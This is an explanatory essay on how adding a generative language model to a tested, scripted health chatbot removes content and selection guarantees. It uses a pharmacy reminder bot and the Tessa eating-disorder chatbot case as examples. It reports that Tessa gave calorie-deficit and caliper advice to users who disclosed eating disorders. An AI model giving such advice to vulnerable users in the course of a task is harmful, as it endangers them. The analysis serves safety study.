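# How adding a generative model to a tested scripted chatbot can undo its safety properties

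## Scripted dialogue systems and what testing them establishes

A chatbot, or dialogue system, is a computer program that exchanges messages with people in ordinary language. In a scripted system, often called rule-based, people write every message in advance and rules determine which one the program sends. A famous early example is ELIZA, a 1966 program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist. It picked a keyword out of the user's sentence and put it into a stock question. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives the example of a user who mentioned their mother and was asked to say more about her. Users still grew attached to the program. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) recounts that some of them asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed.

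Later developers took the method into health care. Woebot, founded in 2017, led its users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, and Wysa is another mental-health chatbot that began with a script. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* reports that the Woebot app closed in 2025 and that Wysa now combines generative AI with a deterministic framework. An operator (the organisation that offers a chatbot and is responsible for it) can therefore end up with a language model inside a product that was tested when it was scripted. Some of the product's safety properties (statements of what it must always or never do) still hold after the addition and others don't, depending on what made each one hold before.

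### The parts of a scripted system

In *Dialogue Systems Engineering*, Nakano, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025) describe the usual architecture of a dialogue system as a pipeline. One module interprets the user's words, a second tracks the conversation, a third chooses an action and a fourth puts it into words. A scripted system has simple versions of these parts: input matching, a conversation state, transition rules and a table of messages.

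Suppose a pharmacy offers a scripted bot that reminds people by text message to take their medicine. (*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* mentions a similar real agent, which counsels patients with atrial fibrillation on keeping to their medication.) The pharmacy's bot has ten messages, and the pharmacy requires that it never state how much medicine to take.

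| No. | Message | When the rules send it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is time for your morning medicine. Have you taken it? | At the morning hour |
| 2 | It is time for your evening medicine. Have you taken it? | At the evening hour |
| 3 | Thank you. I have noted that. | After a yes |
| 4 | All right. I will remind you again in half an hour. | After a first "not yet" |
| 5 | The leaflet in the box explains what to do about late medicine. | After a second "not yet" |
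| 6 | I cannot answer questions about your medicine. Your pharmacist can. | After a question |
| 7 | If you think you have taken too much, ring the emergency number now. | After words that suggest an overdose |
| 8 | You may be in danger. Please ring the crisis line or the emergency number now. | After a suicidal statement |
| 9 | I did not understand. Please answer yes or no. | When nothing matches |
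| 10 | I have stopped your reminders. Write START to begin again. | After STOP |

At eight in the morning the bot sends message 1, and a user answers "not yet, still at work". Input matching compares this text with lists of words and phrases, finds "not yet" and attaches the label LATER. The conversation state is a short record, which here shows that the morning reminder is open and that the user has not postponed it. A transition rule for this combination of state and label selects message 4, changes the record to one postponement and starts a timer. The program then looks up the fourth entry in the table and sends it. If the user had written the same words half an hour later, the record would already have shown one postponement, and a different rule would have selected message 5.

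Matching turns the user's text *x* into a label *f(x)*. The transition rules take the current state *s* and that label, and return a new state and a number *k* between 1 and 10. The bot then sends *M(k)*, the *k*-th message in the table.

### What reading the messages proves

A system's output set is the set of all messages it can send. The reminder bot's output set has ten messages, *M(1)* to *M(10)*, and every reply in every conversation is one of them. Reading all ten shows that none contains a dose (message 4 mentions half an hour, which is a time). This proves that the bot cannot give a dose in any conversation, however long or strange.

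The proof does not use *f* or the transition rules, so its conclusion holds even if the matching is hopeless and the rules are full of mistakes. A property that holds for every input because of how the system is built is called a guarantee by construction. "No message states a dose" is one example. It is also a content property, which is a safety property about what the messages say. A finite table can guarantee content properties by construction with almost no extra work.

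The guarantee holds only if the table is closed, however. Many scripted messages contain a slot that the program fills during the conversation, as ELIZA's questions did. To take a contrived example, if the pharmacy rewrote message 3 as "Thank you" followed by whatever name the user had typed at registration, a user who registered as "take 40 mg" would receive a dosing instruction from the bot. The guarantee covers only text that somebody has read, so each slot needs a reviewed list of permitted fillings.

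A second requirement is that a suicidal statement always brings message 8. This is a selection property, a safety property about which message the system sends when. Reading the ten messages establishes that message 8 exists and is soundly worded, but not that the bot will send it when it should. If a user answers the evening reminder with "yes, and it's the last thing I'll ever need", the bot matches "yes" and replies "Thank you. I have noted that.", a message any reviewer would have approved on its own.

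A reviewer can check part of the selection property by reading the script. If the bot distinguishes six states and eight labels, the reviewer can go through all 48 combinations and confirm, for example, that the label DANGER leads to message 8 in every state. Reading can't establish that the bot will assign the right label to a user's text, because people can write anything. Some systems avoid this problem by replacing free text with buttons. Most of the patient-facing systems in an earlier review that *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks* cites offered a multiple choice at each turn. With only a handful of buttons, a reviewer can check selection completely, but users can report only what the buttons offer. *An intention-oriented multi-agent dialogue system for patient-centered decision-making* describes the same tradeoff in finite-state systems, which make few errors but allow little flexibility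 because they lead the user through predefined steps.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) provides the best record of such failures. It describes work on Tessa, a chatbot whose later history is covered in the next section. When the bot asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and the scripted reply congratulated her on her hard work. The program classified "No, sorry" as a yes. Another user wrote that she was "only hurting myself" with negative talk about her body. The phrase triggered the crisis module, and the conversation looped until she gave up. Woebot had similar trouble in 2018, when critics attacked it for inadvertently endorsing child sexual exploitation, according to BBC Science Focus' *Rise of the therapy chatbots*.

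The "Don't eat" exchange also shows how narrow a content property has to be. "The bot never encourages fasting" doesn't qualify, because what a word of praise encourages depends on the remark it answers, so nobody can check the claim from the table alone. The reminder bot has the same weakness. If it sends message 3 in reply to "yes, I took six", the user may well read that as approval of taking six, even though the message states no dose.

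### Three things that people call validation

Strictly, a system is validated only when someone has tested a specific version of it, with specific users and for a specific use, and has recorded the results. In practice, people use the word for quite different kinds of evidence.

Expert review of the messages takes the least effort. Woebot Health wrote that its own writers had composed every line and its clinicians had reviewed it, and that for clinical programs it also had the lines rated for how closely they followed the treatment behind the program. This is the company's own account, though Scientific American also reported that clinicians had approved every response from Woebot and Wysa in advance. Software engineers would call this static testing, because nobody runs the program. Review can settle whether the messages have a given content property, provided that the reviewers read all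 of them and know what to look for. For message selection, it can at most catch mistakes in the rules.

Someone has to check the rest by reading conversations. Chan and colleagues divided the transcripts among seven reviewers, who read them monthly from December 2019 to May 2020. The transcripts contained 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and about 105,000 messages from the bot, and reading them took at most 60 hours. The reviewers found many faults that no one had foreseen when writing the dialogue. But they worked without a rubric, and the team did not measure whether they agreed with one another. Some repairs also caused new faults. After the team added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID, people found that they could no longer unsubscribe.

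From 10 March 2020 on, after many changes, the team read another 26,305 lines of user comments and found several minor errors but no serious ones. This is statistical evidence, meaning support for a property that comes from a sample of conversations in which it held. If each comment has an independent chance *p* of a serious failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* comments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 26,305 comments, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 8,800, which would mean about six serious failures in as many comments as the study had. The true uncertainty is larger, since comments from one user are not independent and reviewers overlook things.

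The study gives much weaker evidence about rare events. Its 52,000 comments are a very small sample for testing the selection property that matters most, because they triggered the crisis module only nine times, at least once by mistake. Even if all nine had been real crises and the bot had handled each correctly, the same calculation would be consistent with a failure rate of about 28 percent. The count also leaves out any suicidal statements that did not trigger the module.

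A randomized trial instead tests whether people who use the system do better on average than people who do not. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, assigned 34 students to Woebot and 36 to an electronic book about depression. After two to three weeks, the Woebot group scored lower on a standard depression questionnaire (11.1 points against 13.7), but the groups did not differ on anxiety. The study was small and unblinded, and the company that made Woebot took part in it, so it is early evidence of benefit. It provides little evidence about safety whatever the outcome, because a trial in which none of 34 users came to harm would not rule out harm to one user in twelve.

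Woebot's decision tree stayed the same throughout the trial, so the result applies to that tree. The trial and a transcript review both describe how one version behaved with one group of people, and neither provides a guarantee that follows from how the system is built. Only reading the messages gave a result for all conversations, and that depended on the table being short enough to read.

### How a language model produces a reply

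A language model is a neural network and has no such table. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, it takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In their example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for", with smaller values for other words. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If the first token was "all", the next is "the" with a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until the reply is complete.

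The output set of such a program is technically finite, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens, roughly the length of a short text message. Most are gibberish with negligible probability, but the sensible ones alone are far too many for anyone to read. If a language model composes the reminder bot's messages, the proof that the bot never states a dose fails, because it requires someone to read every possible message. The bot may still never state a dose, but support for that claim can now come only from samples of conversations or from an added mechanism that restricts what reaches the user.

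Random draws also mean that the same question can get different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness through a setting called temperature; at zero, the program always takes the most probable token. This should make replies repeatable, but often it does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that 1,000 runs of a single prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The serving software caused the variation. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds up rounded numbers. This can slightly alter a sum and change which of two nearly equally probable tokens the program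 picks. After the company's researchers rewrote the relevant routines, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the program ran more slowly.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, 2026) also found that token probabilities vary noticeably between runs, even with settings that should prevent this, unless they are close to 0 or 1. All the models tested behaved similarly. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) repeated prompts to two small models. Distinct replies made up about 24 and 9 percent of runs at temperature zero, and about 99 percent for both models at 0.7. The study has a single author, tested older models, and compared only wording, so many of the distinct replies may have meant the same thing.

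For safety properties, repeatability is a smaller problem than untested prompts. Even a perfectly repeatable model is only guaranteed to give the same reply to exactly the same prompt, and users send prompts that the tester didn't try. When Nicholson swapped in synonyms and slightly reworded the prompts, still at temperature zero, the share of distinct replies from one of the models rose from 24 to 57 percent.

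### Classifiers inside "rule-based" products

Many products called "rule-based" already contain components trained on data. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* lists intent recognition, which estimates what a user wants from a message, among the methods of rule-based chatbots. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that Woebot used language processing at set points in its tree to choose the next branch. The eating-disorder bot used a proprietary algorithm to sort users' comments into positive, negative and unsure, so Chan and colleagues called it a hybrid.

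Components of this kind are classifiers, which take a text and return one label from a fixed list. In the reminder bot, a classifier would replace the word lists (the function *f*). The dose proof does not depend on *f*, so it would still hold. However badly the classifier errs, the worst outcome is that the bot sends the wrong one of ten messages, all of which somebody has read.

Selection properties do depend on how the system classifies a user's message, and the evidence for them is statistical. Woebot Health said it monitored its classifiers for accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, and recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm. For suicidal statements, low recall means more people in danger get an ordinary reply, and low precision means more users get caught in the sort of loop that followed "hurting myself". A well-trained classifier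 may do better than a word list on both measures, but neither can guarantee correct detection in free text.

A product's label is therefore a poor guide. Woebot Health noted that people widely described its bot as "AI-powered", while the company itself called it rules-based, and both descriptions were fair. The content properties depend on whether any component can show users text that no person has read beforehand.

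## The Tessa case: a tested eating-disorder chatbot that began to give diet advice

Tessa was a chatbot that led women through Body Positive, a course for preventing eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that developed it. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* reports that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, funded the team in 2018 and made Tessa available on its website from February 2022. X2AI, a San Francisco company later renamed Cass, supplied the chatbot platform and operated Tessa for NEDA. In May 2023 Tessa gave weight-loss advice to people who had mentioned their eating disorders, and NEDA took it offline.

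### What the researchers wrote and what the platform added

Body Positive adapted an older internet course, Student Bodies, which had worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants. Moderators were too expensive to use with large numbers of people, so the researchers tried a chatbot. Chan and colleagues describe the new version as having an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order, on subjects such as the thin ideal, media images, healthy eating, exercise and bingeing. It was for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder, who used it by text message or Facebook Messenger, ideally for two conversations a week.

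The researchers wrote the course's messages and revised them as they read transcripts. By the end of their six-month review they were finding only minor errors, but earlier they had found other replies like the praise for "Don't eat" and the looping crisis alarm. In one exchange, the bot asked when the user had felt best about her body, and she wrote "When I was underweight and could see my bones". The bot replied that it was "awesome" that she could recognize a moment of confidence.

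The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. The reply to "Don't eat" became a thank-you for thinking about the question, which no longer praised fasting but did not address it either. In an earlier abstract, Chan and colleagues reported that they found no evidence that such repairs improved users' outcomes. Still, a person had written every bad reply in the course, so someone could find and rewrite it.

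Even in the tested version, however, part of what Tessa did came from X2AI's general platform rather than the researchers' script. The platform had modules for handling crises and responding to swearing, and functions for unsubscribing and for recognizing and answering questions. Keywords such as "Unsubscribe", or just a question mark, triggered them. The false crisis alarm came from one of these modules. When the bot asked another user how she might avoid negative talk about bodies, she wrote that she could "change the subject", and the platform treated this as a command to leave the exercise. The researchers then switched off the triggers that Body Positive didn't need and kept the crisis module.

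The script had no answers to most questions. When one user asked what the bot's proposed pledge of "no fat talk" meant, the bot replied that it might have an answer later, "but the right response is not coming to me at the moment". The team wrote new lines telling users that the bot had no good answer and steering them back to the previous prompt, rather than trying to foresee every question. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, later explained in Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023) that a closed system that didn't understand a user would ask the user to repeat the remark or try something new, and would not search the internet. This annoyed users, but it also meant that a question about losing weight could bring an evasive or irrelevant reply and not a new diet plan.

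Chan and colleagues wrote that if the chatbot proved effective, the next step would be to run it with large populations, collect examples and use them to train an AI-driven version. They thus had no objection in principle to a bot that composes its own replies, but wanted to collect the examples first.

### The randomized trial

Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues reported a randomized trial of the scripted course in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. MDedge, a medical news site, gives the group sizes as 352 and 348. The women's average age was 21, and about 85 percent were White.

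| Outcome | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about weight and shape | Larger reduction with the chatbot (d = −0.20, p = .03) | Larger reduction with the chatbot (d = −0.19, p = .04) |
| Belief in the thin ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | Larger reduction with the chatbot (d = −0.29, p = .003) | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
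| Odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder, chatbot against waiting list | 2.37 times as high (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 times as high (95% interval 1.26 to 3.59) |

The value *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. The trial mainly aimed to reduce two risk factors, but only one improved more with the chatbot, with p-values just under the usual threshold of .05. The result for new eating disorders is more striking, but the researchers wrote only that the course "may" reduce onset.

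A comparison with a waiting list shows whether the chatbot is better than nothing, but not whether it is better than a leaflet or another course. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who sits on NEDA's research advisory council, made this point to MDedge and called the design "very preliminary". The trial's sponsors included NEDA's research fund and American and Swedish public funders. Like the Woebot trial, this one tested whether the chatbot helped people, not whether its individual messages were safe.

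NEDA put the bot on its website about two months after the trial was published. Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that she had never seen research reach practice so fast. She said at the time that NEDA would offer Tessa to people who screened positive for an eating disorder or for a high risk of one, but The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that NEDA meant it for visitors at risk, not those with a disorder. The trial's results on onset come from women who did not yet have a disorder.

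### The 2022 upgrade

NEDA paid nothing for the service, and Cass administered the software throughout. Michiel Rauws, the founder and chief executive of Cass, told The Wall Street Journal that his company added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), he described the change as part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature". This feature used a generative model, so Tessa could send sentences that nobody had written in advance. The Wall Street Journal reported that the component was added after the February launch, but neither report gives a more exact date.

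Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. In The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023), he said that Cass had restricted Tessa to specific topics and given it "a lot of guardrails" (checks on a generative model's inputs or outputs).

Cass has not explained how the software decided when to use the feature. The platform already recognized questions, and the scripted Tessa had answered most of them by saying it had nothing to offer, so an "enhanced" question feature would presumably supply the missing answers. This is an inference from the feature's name and the 2022 study, and neither Cass nor NEDA has confirmed it. If it is correct, the upgrade addressed what Chan and colleagues had named as the bot's most common problem, its poor handling of unforeseen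 input, but also removed the fixed reply that had kept Tessa from improvising on diet.

### Complaints before May 2023

In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation in Massachusetts, sent in screenshots of a conversation with Tessa, and NEDA passed them on. The bot had advised her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Ostroff saw this as diet culture, the habit of dividing food into good and bad that treatment tries to undo. The snack advice quickly disappeared from the bot.

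Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft disagree about where the diet advice came from. Rauws told Michigan Public that the wording was part of Tessa's "pre-scripted language" and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft replied that her team had not designed Tessa to offer such advice and that it was not part of the original rule-based program. Rauws's account is plausible because Body Positive had a conversation on healthy eating and asked users to set a goal for it. They could both be right if the text was prewritten but came from Cass's platform or from a later addition to the script. The message table of October 2022 would settle the question, but no one has published it. If Fitzsimmons-Craft is right, text from outside the tested program was reaching users within eight months of the launch, whether a person or a model wrote it.

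Ostroff considered the distinction irrelevant to someone with an eating disorder, who receives the same harmful message either way. The harm is the same, but the distinction matters a good deal for fixing the chatbot, because deleting a line from a script removes it for every future user, while a generative model can produce the same advice in other words.

Rauws also described a second incident, early in 2023. He said the question feature had produced an answer outside NEDA's guidelines, NEDA had notified Cass, and Cass had dealt with it at once. He gave no details, citing the user's privacy. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If his account is accurate, someone at NEDA had seen and reported a generated answer months before the public failure, perhaps without realizing that a model had written it.

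The first of these complaints is hard to reconcile with The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), which reports that 5,200 people had used Tessa before the end of May without complaints to NEDA. NEDA had received Ostroff's screenshots and forwarded them.

### Maxwell's conversation and the shutdown

In March 2023, NEDA's helpline staff told their employer they had formed a union. A few days later, NEDA announced it would close the helpline. KFF Health News obtained a recording in which the chair of NEDA's board spoke of "a transition to Tessa". NEDA later denied that the bot was a replacement, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had never designed it as one. But nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year, and after NPR reported the closure on 24 May, Tessa's traffic rose by 600 percent. According to Cass, many of the new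 visitors were testing the bot with questions about weight loss and healthy eating.

One of them was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had lived with an eating disorder for years. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and its reply included "healthy eating habits". When she asked what these were, the bot sent ten tips, three of which she considered restrictive. Over about 35 minutes, it recommended that she lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It also suggested measuring herself with skin-fold calipers. When Maxwell replied that she had used them during her eating disorder, the bot suggested where to buy a pair. The Wall Street Journal, which reviewed screenshots, mentions daily weigh-ins, while The New York Times mentions a weekly one.

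Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar advice from Tessa. She told it that she had gained weight, hated her body and had an eating disorder, and it still recommended counting calories and a "safe daily calorie deficit".

Such advice is ordinary, but giving any weight-loss advice to users with eating disorders was an error. The Wall Street Journal notes that losing one to two pounds a week could be considered generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but that doctors consider the same advice inappropriate for someone with anorexia. This may explain how the limits Rauws described could have been in place without preventing the failure, since a respectable source on weight loss may well recommend a calorie deficit, and Tessa did add that the user should consult a healthcare provider.

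Maxwell told Yahoo Life that when she asked whether the tips would help her lose weight, the bot replied with its description of Body Positive. Scripted and generated messages therefore seem to have alternated within one conversation, which would fit a design where the model was used only at certain points. Conason's experience fits less well with the idea that the feature only answered questions, because her known remarks were statements.

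Reporters who tried the bot mostly saw failures typical of a scripted chatbot, which alone gave no reason to suspect a generative model. WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) describes a reporter who was sent the introduction and terms of service several times but got no reply when asking what the program was. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* describes a test in which Tessa failed to respond to "I hate my body".

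NEDA's vice president of communications, Sarah Chase, at first commented on Maxwell's post that the claim was "a flat out lie". Chase apologized after Maxwell sent screenshots, and then deleted her comments. She had earlier told Gizmodo that the chatbot "can't go off script", which had been true of the version the researchers tested. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

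### What NEDA and Cass said afterwards

In its first explanations, NEDA assumed that Tessa was still limited to approved responses. In a statement printed with Cheddar's *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*, NEDA wrote that someone had "hacked" the chatbot over the weekend and that the chatbot had somehow gone beyond those responses. After Cass reported unusual activity, Thompson wrote of "bad actors trying to trick Tessa" in an email quoted in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*. She told Gizmodo about a "bug".

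Trick questions alone cannot explain the advice, because no input can make a closed table return a calorie target that isn't in it. Either someone had added the advice to the table, or Tessa had gained the ability to generate text. WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* (2023) reports that Fitzsimmons-Craft, after reading Maxwell's conversation, suspected an error or "a feature turned on" that allowed something like ChatGPT inside a program not built for it.

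Cass took about a week to confirm this. Rauws did not answer WIRED's questions. When The Wall Street Journal first asked whether Cass had added an AI component to Tessa, he said that the company used AI to interpret what users typed and that some of its chatbots had generative AI. He did not say whether Tessa was one of them. Early in June, Thompson told The New York Times that NEDA was still waiting to learn how the content had entered "a closed program". Rauws then described the 2022 upgrade to reporters.

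Cass and NEDA then disagreed about whether Cass had permission to make the change. Rauws said it was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA told Cheddar that the arrangement was to run Body Positive "with zero opportunity for generative programming". Neither organisation has published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether it excluded generated text, expressly allowed it, or merely allowed Cass to upgrade its platform.

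Thompson told Michigan Public that nobody had informed NEDA of the changes and that it "did not and would not have approved them". In his published remarks, Rauws defends the company's right to make the change but does not claim that Cass told NEDA beforehand. They could both be right if the contract gave Cass a general right to update the software. Rauws's account of early 2023 counts somewhat against NEDA, because a complaint about a generated answer was a chance to learn of the feature. But he did not say that Cass had explained the cause when it fixed the answer.

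### Whether Tessa was ever rule-based

In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) dispute the account given so far, in which the tested Tessa was a scripted system that a later addition changed. They point out that the bot already contained a "proprietary AI algorithm" for delivering nuanced responses, and conclude that it was "not truly rule-based". They cite as evidence that Tessa replied "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" to the user who wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements.

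They are right about the label, since Chan and colleagues themselves called the bot a hybrid. But the example shows a fault in the script, which took too little account of what the user had written. Chan and colleagues present that cheerful reply as a prewritten response that went to everyone, and they list the algorithm's sorting of comments by tone among the remedies. A purely rule-based bot can make the same mistake, as can any system that sends a fixed line after an open question.

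The algorithm chose among existing messages, whereas the 2022 question feature, by Rauws's description, wrote new ones. Tessa had therefore always used AI, but as far as the published descriptions show, its messages were prewritten until the upgrade.

Sharp and colleagues also make a second argument, which this objection does not affect. They write that nobody can assume results for a rule-based chatbot will hold for an AI chatbot, or that results for an AI chatbot will hold after a software upgrade. They think both problems likely contributed to Tessa's failure.

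### What has never been published

The available accounts of the case come from interviews and emailed statements, mostly from the two weeks after the shutdown. Cass has not named the language model or published the instructions it gave the model, the sources the model could use, or the design of the guardrails. The exact date of the upgrade is also unknown, and there is no known record of tests that Cass ran before activating the feature for an eating-disorder charity.

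The only figures for the extent of the failure come from Cass. Thompson reported that the company had found about 25 messages with unhealthy content, such as instructions to cut calories, among 25,000 from the holiday weekend, or 0.1 percent. Rauws told The New York Times that "this feature" had departed from its guidelines 0.1 percent of the time, which is a different rate. The 25,000 messages were "exchanged" with Tessa, so they probably include users' own messages and scripted replies. If they do, the failure rate among generated answers alone would be higher. Cass has not explained how it decided which messages were unhealthy. Maxwell's exchange alone contained several pieces of diet advice, so the 25 messages might come from only a handful of conversations.

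The count also covers only one weekend, although the feature had been active since some point in 2022. The total number of users is unclear too. Thompson told VentureBeat it was 5,289 and told Gizmodo it was more than 2,500. Nobody outside Cass can determine how many of them received weight-loss advice before Maxwell did, or how many had an eating disorder. There is also little information about how users were affected. Joanna Kandel, who led another charity, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, told The New York Times that its helpline had received calls from people who were very upset by their conversations with Tessa.

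Thompson said after the shutdown that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the university researchers had revalidated all of its content. None of the three parties, NEDA, the researchers or Cass, seems to have published a first-hand account of the failure since. *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025), a paper proposing safety software for health chatbots, still relies on 2023 press reports for its timeline.

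Without such an account, the two versions of Tessa are easy to confuse. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*, Thompson herself mentioned the trial with 700 women when responding to the complaints. A later commentary, *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the 2023 suspension of a chatbot, evidently Tessa, as proof that AI models can fail despite "validation through randomized controlled trials". But that trial tested the version whose answers the researchers had written in advance.

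## Where a generative model can be added, and what each addition removes

Nakano and colleagues point out that the modules of a dialogue pipeline depend little on one another, so engineers can replace one without rebuilding the rest. An operator can therefore add a language model to a scripted system at a single point and leave the other rules and messages unchanged. A model added in this way is a generative layer. It can go in six main places, ranging from the most restricted, where the model only interprets what the user wrote, to the least restricted, where it runs the whole conversation.

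A product can combine several of these additions. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) added a generative model to Lilobot, a rule-based program that plays a bullied child so that new volunteers at a Dutch children's helpline can practise. The model interpreted the trainees' messages, reworded the child's approved replies and answered whatever the rules did not recognize. Of 37 people who tried both versions, 26 preferred the one with the model. The experiment measured how believable and engaging people found the program, but did not test whether its replies stayed within limits.

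The pharmacy's reminder bot can illustrate how each addition affects those limits. Suppose a user writes "I missed two pills, how many do I take now?" The scripted version matches this input to the label QUESTION, and its rules then send message 6, which refers the user to the pharmacist.

### Interpreting messages and choosing replies

The most cautious operator uses the model only to replace the word lists. The model receives the user's text and the eight possible labels, perhaps with examples of each, and returns a label. Because a language model can produce any text, the program has to check that the output is one of the eight labels and send message 9 if it isn't. The dose proof still holds, as it would with any other classifier in this position. If the model mistakes the missed-pills question for a "not yet", the user receives message 4 or 5, which doesn't help much but doesn't give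 a number of pills.

The word list was an unreliable way to recognize suicidal statements, but it provided one small guarantee. If the list contained "end my life" and the program checked it before anything else, every message with those words triggered message 8, and a reviewer could confirm this by reading the program. A model will probably recognize many phrasings that the list misses, but nobody can prove that it will always catch this one. The pharmacy can keep the guarantee by checking the old list before running the model.

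Tests of this arrangement are encouraging but small. Al Owayyed and colleagues wrote 12 test messages containing 14 intents. The model identified all 14, the rule-based version 12, and the median human coder 13. By the calculation used earlier for Tessa's crisis module, a perfect score on 14 intents is compatible with an error rate as high as about 19 percent.

Sharma, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection*, tested a similar design with nine children at a robotics camp. Their program asked scripted questions, and a small model judged whether each free-text answer was good enough to move on. The model disagreed with the human coders in 13 of 88 cases. In 12 of those, it accepted an inadequate answer, such as the single word "because", and the script went on to the next question. The equivalent in the reminder bot would be to accept a vague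 reply as a yes and record the medicine as taken.

An operator can go further and let the model choose the reply. The model receives the user's text, the recent conversation and the ten numbered messages, and returns a number. The content property still holds as long as the program sends the stored text for that number. If the model writes out the message itself, it may alter the wording.

This arrangement removes the part of the selection property that a reviewer could check by reading the script. No rule now ties the label DANGER to message 8, so even a plainly worded suicidal statement might get a different message. For the missed-pills question, message 5 or 6 would be fine, but message 2 ("It is time for your evening medicine") would not, because someone who has just asked how many pills to take could read it as a cue to take them all.

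### Rewording an approved message

Scripted bots repeat themselves, and an obvious fix is to have a generative model reword their messages. The rules still select each message. The model receives it, usually with the user's text and an instruction to keep the meaning, and writes the version the user gets. In Lilobot, the model received four approved variants of the child's reply and had to produce another in the same tone.

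Suppose the pharmacy has changed message 6 to "Call your pharmacist before taking more." The word "before" makes the call a condition of taking any more pills. Rewriting this as "You can take more, but do call your pharmacist" keeps nearly the same words but gives the permission that the original withheld. "If you're unsure about taking more, call your pharmacist" is harder to catch, because it sounds like the original but exempts anyone who feels sure. A model that is also given the user's question might write "Call your pharmacist before taking the two you missed." This keeps the condition but suggests that two is the right number, though the bot's one firm requirement was never to state a dose.

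These rewordings are invented, but real models make errors of the same kind. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) told GPT-4 to simplify 20 British guidelines on injectable medicines without altering the content. Three intensive-care pharmacists then compared 153 subsections with the originals. At least one pharmacist found an omission in 20 percent of the subsections, a change in meaning in 12 percent and an addition in 5 percent. GPT-4 had changed "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure), and "mg/mL", a concentration, to "mg", an amount.

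Automatic checks are poor at catching such errors. Jones and colleagues also gave each guideline a standard similarity score from 0 to 1. All 20 scored between 0.88 and 0.96, above the 0.815 that earlier researchers reported for pairs of professional translations of the same sentences. One wrong word barely changes such a score, even if it reverses the advice.

Human reviewers can miss problems too. Of the 55 problems, 36 were each noticed by only one of the three pharmacists, and no change in meaning was obvious to all three. Some of the changes may have been trivial, but a single reviewer might also miss most of the serious ones.

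Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested five models newer than GPT-4 for a narrower fault, changes in how certain a text sounds. The models paraphrased sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for patients. The simplified versions changed the expressed certainty in 12.5 to 26.8 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the paraphrases in 24.3 to 38.3 percent. In one example, a report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Four of the five models made medical statements more certain more often than less certain.

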